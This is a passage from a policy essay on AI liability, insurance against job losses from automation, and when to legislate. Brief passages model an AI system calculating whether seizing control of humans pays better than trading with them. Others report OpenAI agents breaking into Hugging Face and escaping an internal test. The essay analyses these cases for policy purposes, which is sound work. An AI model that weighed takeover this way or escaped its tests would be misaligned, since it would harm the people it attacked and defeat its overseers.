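If AI systems increasingly design their successors and make their own decisions, perhaps the law should hold the systems themselves liable for the damage they cause. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund.

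More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do and wrongly assumed that nobody could prove who was liable for them. The Commission never proposed such a status, and by 2020 the Parliament itself was saying that AI systems have no legal personality.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, as companies can. They are concerned with future systems whose goals conflict with ours. In their model, humans and such systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other first, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. With these rights in place, both sides could profit from a long series of small trades, which would give each a reason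 not to attack.

The proposal is mainly meant to prevent conflict, but it is also relevant to liability. An AI system that owns nothing cannot pay damages, whereas one with savings and future earnings has something to lose. It could also buy insurance, and an insurer could charge it more if it behaved badly.

One objection is that such a system would usually be judgment-proof. If an AI agent with $1 million in its account did $1 billion of damage, the victims would receive a thousandth of their loss. A developer could exploit this by giving its riskiest work to agents with almost no money, as some businesses do with subsidiaries that hold few assets. The law could require each agent to carry insurance, but insurers would have the same difficulties pricing it.

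Courts would also find it hard to decide who owed the money. An agent might copy itself 1,000 times, or design a successor and shut down. If the debt stayed with the original, an agent could escape it by making a copy. If the debt passed to every copy and successor, a court would have to decide how much two systems must have in common before one inherits the other's debts. Company law deals with similar questions when one business buys another, but AI agents might be replaced every few hours, far more often than businesses are usually sold.

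Damages would deter an AI system only if losing money interfered with its goals, and rapid self-improvement could change what it had to gain by breaking the law. Suppose trade with humans is worth $10 billion to a system over its whole future, and seizing control would be worth $100 billion. If an attempt to seize control has a 5% chance of success, its expected value is $5 billion, so the system keeps trading. If a better version of the system has a 20% chance, the expected value is $20 billion, and having property and insurance no longer gives the system enough reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein's bargain is therefore most likely to break down when one side is gaining power quickly.

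A more modest version would let an AI system hold an insured account from which victims could be paid quickly, while its developer remained liable for the rest and so still had a reason to be careful. The account would work much like posted collateral, and no one would have to decide whether the system was a person.

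## Insuring people against an economy transformed by AI

The schemes described so far deal with accidents and crimes, but AI that works as intended could also cost people a great deal. If a publisher replaces 500 translators with a cheaper AI system that is just as good, the translators lose their pay, but neither the publisher nor the developer has wronged them. Tort law does not usually make businesses pay for the harm that fair competition does, so if AI took most paid work, the people who lost their incomes would have nobody to sue.

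Workers could not insure one another against mass automation. If one worker in 100 loses a $30,000 job, the other 99 can replace the pay by giving up about $300 each. If 80 lose their jobs, the remaining 20 would have to give up $120,000 each. But unlike human extinction, mass automation would leave somebody able to pay. The economy would probably produce more than before, and much of the gain would go to the owners of AI companies, data centres and anything else that stayed scarce. Insurance against this loss therefore has to give workers a claim on those assets before the jobs disappear.

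### Hanson's insurance for workers

Hanson, who proposed the formula for near misses, also describes a plan for "robots-take-most-jobs insurance" on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It would pay if the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date.

A financial firm would take shares in worldwide funds of stocks, bonds and property, and split each share into two certificates. The first becomes the whole share if a specified event happens by a set date, and otherwise the second does. Workers would buy the first and investors the second.

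Suppose a share costs $100, and the certificate that pays out if the event happens sells for $3, while the other sells for $97. A worker who spends $3,000 gets 1,000 of the $3 certificates. If the event happens, she owns 1,000 shares, worth $100,000 at today's price. If it does not, she loses her $3,000, and the investors who bought the other certificates get $100 shares for $97. The firm that splits the shares takes no risk, because it owes exactly one share for each pair of certificates. As with a catastrophe bond, the payout is funded from the start, so workers don't have to rely on an insurer staying solvent.

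Hanson thinks people could price this insurance long before the event, because buyers and sellers only have to agree on what a certificate is worth and don't need a record of past claims. He thinks now is a good time to start, since many people are worried about AI but most investors still seem to think mass automation is remote, which should keep the certificates cheap. Everyone could also watch the prices for signs that the danger was growing. He would read a price of $3 as a 3% chance, but this is only roughly right, because if mass automation tripled the value of the funds, a 1% chance would justify the same price.

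Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that buys only one year's pay. To provide $30,000 every year at a 5% return, a worker would need $600,000 of shares, and the insurance would cost about $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage. Many workers could not spare that much. He suggests that technology companies could buy certificates for their employees, and cities for their residents, but he has not yet persuaded anyone to try. Regulations may also forbid selling the certificates to workers.

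How well the insurance works depends on the funds that back it. A worldwide fund would own AI companies, but also many businesses that AI might ruin. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share, so their consumption falls by 25%. In this scenario, dividends from AI stocks more than triple, while dividends from other stocks rise by 20%. AI stocks would still only partly protect households, because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable equity privately, and some of the companies that will profit do not exist yet.

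Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, says that AI agents generated nearly all of the paper and that its Proposition 3, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. The model is therefore better as an illustration than as evidence. SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026, so ordinary investors can now buy some of the equity they were missing, but they still cannot buy shares in companies that have not been founded yet.

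### The Windfall Clause

Another approach is to get the money from AI companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that these companies make a binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformation of the economy could produce them. The amount depends on how a company's profits compare with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

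| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate donated | Profits in this bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. It can afford this because it owes nothing unless it earns those profits.

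The promise would raise much less money if several companies shared the windfall. If ten companies earned $500 billion each, their total profits would be the same, but each would owe only $2.32 billion, so total donations would fall from $488 billion to about $23 billion. Donations would also fall if most of the profit went to businesses that use AI and had never signed the clause.

Accounting profits can lag far behind a company's value, too. Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have owed nothing under the clause. Yet investors valued it at about $1.1 trillion in November. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies might use loopholes or creative accounting to shrink their reported profits. Careful drafting and monitoring would help, but they admit the clause alone could not stop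 a company determined to break its commitment.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Shares avoid the problem of waiting for profits, because they rise in value as soon as investors expect those profits. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to hand over half its equity as a one-time tax. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the shares would go into a national fund that would pay Americans a 5% dividend each year. The LPE Project, which supports the idea, points out that existing shareholders would bear most of the cost.

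Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay each American $1,000 a year. The fund holds the right assets, but its shares would have to become about 30 times as valuable before one person's dividend could replace a $30,000 wage.

OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its shares and wants other developers to do the same. The talks were very preliminary in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. A 5% stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill would pay each American about $100 a year. Axios also notes that owning shares in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in its decisions about whether to restrict the company's models.

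In October Anthropic announced its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, and lets the board add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. At a company value of $1.1 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $55 billion. If the company's value rose by half from the baseline and the board added the 2%, the fund would be worth 2.1 times as much as at the baseline. But Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline. The company would own the fund and has said only that it "might explore" payments to particular groups, so laid-off workers would have no right to money from it.

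Elon Musk has promised to give every American child a share in SpaceX. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) puts the total at close to $11 billion, or about $148 per child. Because the children would own the shares themselves, they would at least not depend on a company's later generosity.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. His team calls it "an insurance policy" in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Part of the money would come from a tax on AI use and part from warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* explains that the price would be so high that the warrants would pay off only if AI companies were wildly successful.

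Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and the government holds warrants to buy 100 million of them at $300 each. The warrants pay nothing if the shares reach $250, but $70 billion if they reach $1,000. Because they pay only after a large rise, warrants are a cheap way to insure against a future in which AI companies capture the gains from automation. This insurance could fail if free, openly published models take the jobs, because developers' shares might not rise enough for the warrants to pay.

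### When should the payments start?

A fund can pay dividends whether or not anyone has lost a job, but a programme to replace lost wages needs a trigger. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed wage insurance and cash payments that would start automatically once job losses passed set thresholds, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's Plan to Save Your Job*. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that relies mainly on the unemployment rate. Both companies have an interest in making rapid automation look manageable.

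| US unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, partly funded with AI shares, and wage insurance |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for people whose benefits run out, and rules to slow job losses |
| Above historical peaks | Still longer benefits that move towards a common rate, with new taxes, public funds or a basic income as options to study |

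Wage insurance helps people who lose one job and take another that pays less. For example, someone whose salary falls from $60,000 to $40,000 might receive half the difference, or $10,000 a year, for two years. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes get people back to work and can pay for themselves, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance does nothing for people who cannot find any job, so it would fail in Hanson's scenario.

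Hanson's participation rate does not fall when people lose their jobs but keep looking for work, because they still count as part of the labour force. The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking. If AI eliminated half of all jobs, Hanson's certificates would pay nothing as long as everyone kept looking, and Anthropic's payments might never start if everyone gave up. The share of adults who have a job would fall in both cases, so it would be a better trigger.

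Even that measure would miss people who kept their jobs at much lower pay. Besides a lasting fall in participation, Bores's triggers include falling wages in sectors exposed to AI and productivity growth without job growth, according to Particle.news' *New York Candidate Unveils ‘AI Dividend’ Tied to Measured Job Loss*. Claims for unemployment benefit would be a poor substitute, since Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that they did not rise with unemployment in 2026.

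Hanson's threshold is also severe. If participation fell from 60% to 12%, the labour force would have shrunk by four-fifths and his insurance would still not pay out. Workers could recover some money before the threshold was reached by selling their certificates, which would become more valuable as the event looked more likely.

None of these statistics can show that AI caused the losses. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes special help for coders and favours a safety net that helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) considers the American system badly outdated and proposes modernising it before mass layoffs begin. Congress could follow both proposals by improving benefits for everyone and using a trigger that doesn't depend on what caused the job losses.

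### People in other countries

Most of these schemes would pay only Americans. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American model would get nothing from Sanders's fund or Bores's dividend, and her own government might have no AI company to tax. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to Anthropic's framework.

Hanson's certificates would cover anyone who could buy them, but the people who most needed them could least afford them. Hanson prefers worldwide funds because a region that loses its main industry may be unable to support its unemployed by taxing their neighbours. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to distribute their donations internationally, which is a major advantage of the Windfall Clause. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said she expects the company's success to help people worldwide share in AI's prosperity (Boston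 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*), but the terms of its fund do not require this.

### Would anyone honour the contracts?

Certificates, shares and promises to donate have value only while courts and markets work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that there would be less damage if more people had insurance.

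This reply is stronger than it may seem. A government with millions of desperate voters might seize the property of anyone who had prospered, and if only a few workers were insured, they would be easy targets. But politicians would have a strong reason to protect certificates that most voters held. The reply would fail if AI systems, or a small group that controlled them, no longer had to obey courts or voters, although shares and taxes would not protect workers then either.

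A reader of *Foom Liability* questioned whether markets would stay solvent and liquid in "weird futures". Workers who owned $100,000 of shares might find few buyers because millions of others were selling to pay the rent. Funds that paid regular dividends would reduce this problem, since people could live partly on the income.

### Why not just tax the winners?

A government could tax the people who gained from AI and support the people who lost, without any certificates or corporate promises. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. The tax would reach companies that refused to sign anything, and elected governments would decide how to spend the money.

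In Chen's model, how much a tax on AI owners helps ordinary households depends on how much the economy grows. In a more extreme version, total consumption rises tenfold, but ordinary households' share shrinks so much that they consume half as much as before. If the government taxed AI owners at 30% and wasted 27% of the money, those households would consume 3.5 times as much as before. In the version where total consumption rises by only 50%, the same tax would leave them only slightly better off than before. Chen concludes that it may be worth designing such transfers in advance.

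The current tax system would not collect this money automatically. Anthropic's framework notes that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so the government would collect a smaller share of a growing economy as income moved from workers to owners. Representative Greg Casar has proposed taxing AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small units of text that models process, to fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

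O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a voluntary promise needs only a company's agreement, not the political majority that a large tax reform requires. The promise is also cheap if made early. They calculate that a company with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion would put the cost of its promise to donate $488 billion a year at only about $649 million. American law gives managers wide freedom to donate, and courts judge their decisions by what they knew at the time. If the chance rose to 20%, the same promise would cost about $13 billion, and shareholders would have much more reason to object.

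A Windfall Clause signed early leaves room for later taxes, since it could reduce the company's donation if the donation and taxes together became too heavy a burden. Congress could also pass a tax now that starts only after mass job losses. A later Congress could repeal that tax before anyone paid it, whereas a company cannot cancel a binding contract on its own. But someone outside the company must be able to enforce the contract, so the clause should give an independent body the right to inspect the company's accounts and sue for the money.

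## Is it too early to design these rules?

Critics think nobody knows enough about advanced AI yet to decide who should pay for the damage from accidents. Lawmakers would have to write liability and insurance rules before knowing whether the accidents were coming. Congress would face the same difficulty if it passed a tax now that took effect only after mass job losses.

"Too early" can mean that insurers cannot yet price the risk, that legislators cannot yet choose liability rules, or that governments should not yet require developers to buy insurance. To price the risk, insurers have to know roughly how likely an accident is. Legislators can choose strict liability while knowing much less, because courts only have to observe the harm after it happens. A government that requires insurance needs someone willing to sell it.

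Any one of these claims can therefore be true while the others are false. A state could make developers strictly liable for biological disasters even if no insurer would quote a price. Munich Re already prices insurance against AI model errors, although nobody seems ready to sell the $2 billion catastrophe policy in Trout's proposed mandate. A government could also make developers set collateral aside before it chose between negligence and strict liability, because victims would need the money under either rule.

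### Europe's plan for compulsory insurance

Two years before ChatGPT was released, the European Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25. The resolution, addressed to the European Commission, called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, meaning whoever controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it. These operators would all have to carry liability insurance, as car owners do. The resolution conceded that high-risk systems were still very rare and that insurers lacked data about them. It said this uncertainty should not make premiums prohibitively high, but left the Commission and insurers to work out how to prevent that.

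The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, was more cautious. It compared three options for its *AI Liability Directive* (2022): make AI claims easier to prove; do that and also impose strict liability with compulsory insurance for the riskiest uses; or make claims easier to prove now and reconsider strict liability and insurance later. It chose the third. Member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law, and the Commission would have reviewed the insurance question five years after that. If the directive had taken effect in 2024, the review would have been due in 2031.

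Citizens, consumer groups and academics who answered the Commission's consultation strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most businesses thought strict liability was disproportionate. The Commission promised to collect evidence in the meantime and to see whether insurers developed suitable policies on their own.

Insurers opposed a mandate regardless of its timing. Insurance Europe, a federation whose members' companies collect about 95% of European premiums, argues that compulsory cover works only in mature markets for similar risks, with plenty of data, competition, reinsurance and willing insurers. In its first response to the directive, it called compulsory AI cover "truly counter-productive" and added that cover would probably be even harder to provide by the time of the review, because there would be more kinds of AI system. On that reasoning, the right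 time might never come. Insurers have an interest in choosing which risks they accept, but they were right that the data were missing.

Their objection is much stronger against Parliament's broad mandate than against one limited to a few frontier developers.

| What compulsory cover needs | Thousands of businesses running AI | A few frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar risks | No | More so, since they train similar models |
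| Data on past losses | Some, for common errors | Almost none for catastrophes |
| Enough insurers and reinsurance | Probably, for small policies | Not for policies in the billions |
| A list of who must buy | Hard to compile | Easy to compile |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Compulsory Insurance*, Faure (2022) proposes requiring financial security only for activities that could cause serious damage and lead to insolvency. A small frontier developer would meet that test, but a florist using a chatbot would not. Anthropic would meet it only for losses far above $20 billion.

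The review never happened because the directive was never adopted. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and that the Commission formally withdrew it that October. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* gives the Commission's reason as "no foreseeable agreement".

### The case for waiting

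People who study AI disagree widely about how soon it will transform society. thezvi has written about possible recursive self-improvement in 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the transformation to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well, and argues that organisations adopt a new tool much more slowly than laboratories improve it. If they are right, courts and insurers will have time to learn from small accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that policies designed for a sudden superintelligence could do harm by concentrating AI in a few companies.

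A legislature doesn't have to settle when transformative AI will arrive before it acts. Suppose a liability law would cost $1 billion a year in useful products that developers withheld, and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year once AI became transformative. Over the next ten years, the law would cost $10 billion. It would prevent $70 billion of harm in that time if transformative AI arrived in three years, and none if it arrived in 20. Passing the law now is worthwhile if the chance of the earlier date is above about 14%, so even someone who thinks the later date is much more likely might support it.

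A law aimed at the wrong danger would prevent less harm. If it prevented only a fifth as much, the chance of early arrival would have to exceed 71% to justify legislating now. The risk of targeting the wrong danger is a better argument for waiting than disagreement about arrival dates. For example, the European Commission published its proposed AI liability directive two months before ChatGPT came out. In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament recommended extending it to general-purpose AI, the kind that frontier developers make.

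Early rules could also protect the companies that are already rich. Anthropic would barely notice a premium that could ruin a start-up, and large companies can afford to send people to every meeting where officials decide what counts as safe.

Courts can develop rules without committing to one theory of the danger. A judge decides a case after an accident, when the facts are available, and later judges can correct mistakes. Dean Ball points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American judges built modern strict product liability mostly without legislation. Judges have also begun to apply tort law to software. For example, a federal appeals court let families sue Snap over a filter that displayed the user's speed.

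A legislature cannot choose to have no liability rules for AI. If it does nothing, ordinary negligence law applies until judges change it. Ball, who is sceptical of tort law, therefore considers doing nothing the riskiest course for developers.

The lack of loss data is a good reason to distrust today's prices, but waiting would not supply that data for catastrophes. Suppose five developers work for ten years without causing one. By the same statistical rule that insurers must apply to clean trials, those 50 combined years would show with 95% confidence only that each developer's yearly risk was below about 6%. Showing that the risk was below 1% would take the same five developers 60 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

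### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change how it develops but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Much of the difficulty with AI liability would be political. Anthropic is worth about $1.1 trillion, so a law that reduced its value by 5% would cost its shareholders $55 billion. Those shareholders, who can include anyone with a brokerage account now that the company is public, have a reason to oppose such a law. Businesses that have signed long contracts assuming a negligence standard would also have a reason to oppose it.

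Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct, because they would get some wrong. He did not conclude that they should always regulate early. Each year, a legislature can adjust how much insurance it requires, but it would find a government backstop much harder to withdraw, as the repeated renewals of the terrorism programme suggest. Exempting developers from liability is also hard to correct, because a later repeal would do little for people already hurt.

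### The case for acting before a disaster

Liability deters a developer only if, when choosing its precautions, the developer expects to be held liable. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would reduce a developer's expected damages by $200 million under strict liability, but not at all under negligence. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that courts will apply strict liability, it expects to save $40 million and does not buy the precaution. A court may impose strict liability after an accident, but that would be too late to change the developer's decision.

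Weil prefers a statute because courts can't announce in advance how they will decide a case that nobody has brought. His argument shows that legislators should decide the liability rule early, but not that they should choose strict liability, since a statute could also make negligence clearer.

Trout and colleagues call the instinct to wait "understandable but mistaken", because insurers tend to withdraw from a risk after a shock, as they did from terrorism in 2001. If Congress waited for an AI disaster before requiring insurance, insurers might no longer be selling it. They also argue that delay holds back useful AI. In one survey they cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions.

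The claim that it is "never too early" for insurers to start pricing risk goes too far. (Trout, who makes this claim, works for AIUC, which would sell more insurance if insurers and their customers accepted it.) An insurer can always name a price, but if the price mostly reflects the insurer's uncertainty, a careful developer will pay about as much as a reckless one. The main benefit of pricing early is what the insurer has to find out before quoting a price.

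In *Foom Liability*, Hanson suggests agreeing first on a formula for near misses and then arguing about the values of *M* and *F*. The formula would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. This approach fits Collingridge's advice, since legislators could start with low values and raise them.

### What changed in 2026

Discussion of high-risk AI is no longer mostly about the future, though Parliament could still describe its own discussion that way in 2020. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. According to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in leading banks to discuss it. Three months after the announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is now very hard to argue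 that governments should wait for evidence that AI systems can attack outsiders without being told to.

The year's events also weakened the argument that courts will adapt case by case. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing, and judges cannot develop the law on accidents that the parties settle privately.

Legislators also cannot assume that insurers will fill the gap on their own. Insurers filed thousands of exclusions for generative AI, and Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. That disclosure shows why some might want to make insurance mandatory, but it also supports Insurance Europe's view that a mandate would fail, because insurers cannot provide coverage beyond their capacity.

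Other arguments for waiting still hold. The incidents did modest damage, so insurers still have no record from which to price a catastrophe. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but its estimates varied too much to establish when AI might transform the economy. There is also more reason to worry that rules would target the wrong danger, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, which rules for released products would not have covered. And Anthropic now has so much cash that requiring it to insure against a $2 billion accident is less urgent than it was two years ago.

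### Rehearsing a disaster with insurers

Insurers can estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened. The Treasury has questioned them every year since 2016, through a "data call" that is part of the terrorism insurance programme. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors want the government to run a similar data call for AI.

Treasury officials write a detailed scenario and ask each insurer to calculate its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much the government would owe. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The officials specify the coordinates of the crash and the length of the cloud outage. An outside firm combines the insurers' answers so that the Treasury does not see any one company's figures.

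All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues put the number of participants in 2017 at more than 700, compared with 57 firms in a voluntary exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. They report that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

An AI exercise could reveal silent cover. In the scenario, a faulty update to a popular model might make customers' agents send payments to the wrong accounts for two days. Every insurer would have to search its policies for ones that might pay, and the government would learn how much the industry stands to lose from a single model. The Treasury could also ask developers how much of the loss they could pay themselves.

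The answers would help officials decide where an industry pool or a backstop should begin. They would not be enough to set premiums, because the insurers estimate the damage but not its probability. If the scenario cost $100 billion, a fair yearly premium for full cover would be $10 million if its yearly probability were 1 in 10,000, but $1 billion if it were 1 in 100.

Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to shift attention away from the least plausible catastrophes. This seems doubtful, since insurers have to respond to whichever scenario the Treasury chooses. They also point out that terrorism looked uninsurable in 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. In that market, however, the government would pay most of the losses from a very large attack.

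They accept that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to model than a plane crash. One of the terrorism programme's scenarios, an attack on nuclear power plants, was estimated to cause losses of more than $240 billion, so insurers have some practice estimating very large losses. Even if their estimates for AI were poor, the exercise would cost little, and officials could stop it at any time.

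### Reporting incidents

Trout and colleagues want American companies to disclose severe AI incidents, much as securities regulators already require for serious cyberattacks. For smaller failures they propose an anonymous, voluntary database, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Schwarcz and Wolff would put reporting ahead of liability. They think reporting could show which safeguards companies are trying and how well they work, which neither insurers nor regulators know now.

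The reports would need to include how much each company uses its systems. Suppose a developer reported 20 failures one year and 40 the next. Its agents would have become safer if they had done four times as much work in the second year, but more dangerous if they had done the same amount. Insurers could use these figures to price coverage for ordinary errors within a few years, although they would still learn little about catastrophes.

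Companies will report less if each report helps someone sue them. A legislature could bar claimants from using the report itself in court but let them prove the same facts with the company's logs and witnesses. Victims would lose much less under this rule than if the developer were exempt from liability.

Lawmakers can adopt both reporting rules and liability, although Schwarcz and Wolff tend to present them as alternatives. Reporting rules don't compensate victims, and a developer that has disclosed a danger may still have little financial reason to remove it.

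### Rules that start later

A legislature could write a rule now that takes effect only on a set date, when AI reaches a certain level of ability, or after a certain amount of harm. Trout and colleagues suggest a simple version, in which British regulators would tell insurers to end silent AI cover by a deadline. Insurers would have time to rewrite their policies, and customers would find out before an accident what cover they had lost.

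Parliament's 2020 resolution included a trigger based on harm. An AI system not on the high-risk list would normally fall under fault-based liability, but strict liability would apply if the system caused repeated serious incidents. If the Commission then added the system to the list, the listing would apply retroactively from the first incident. For example, if an unlisted system hurt people in March and again in August, its operator could be strictly liable for both accidents. Knowing this in advance would give the operator a reason to prevent the March accident.

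This kind of trigger works for liability but not for insurance. No insurer will sell a policy for an accident that has already happened, and after two accidents, insurers might not cover the next one. If the first accident was a catastrophe, the operator could be bankrupt before the insurance requirement took effect.

Any requirement to buy insurance should therefore depend on what a model can do. A statute might, for example, require a developer to buy $2 billion of cover or post collateral within 90 days of a government evaluator finding that its model can carry out a whole cyberattack on a simulated power company. The rule would cost developers very little if no model ever passed the test. Allowing collateral would keep the law from banning a developer just because insurers refused to cover it.

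The test would have to change as the technology did. Parliament wanted the Commission to review its list of high-risk systems at least every six months. Even that might be too slow, because at the current pace the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 2.8 between reviews. The statute should let an agency update the test without new legislation. It should also count a refusal to be tested as a pass, as in an insurance contract with a capability threshold.

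Developers could spend the waiting period lobbying for repeal, but they would have to win a vote. The Commission's plan was much easier to defeat. Even if the directive had passed, the review would have required only a report, with a new proposal "where appropriate". Compulsory insurance would still have needed a separate agreement among the governments and members of Parliament who could not agree on the first step.
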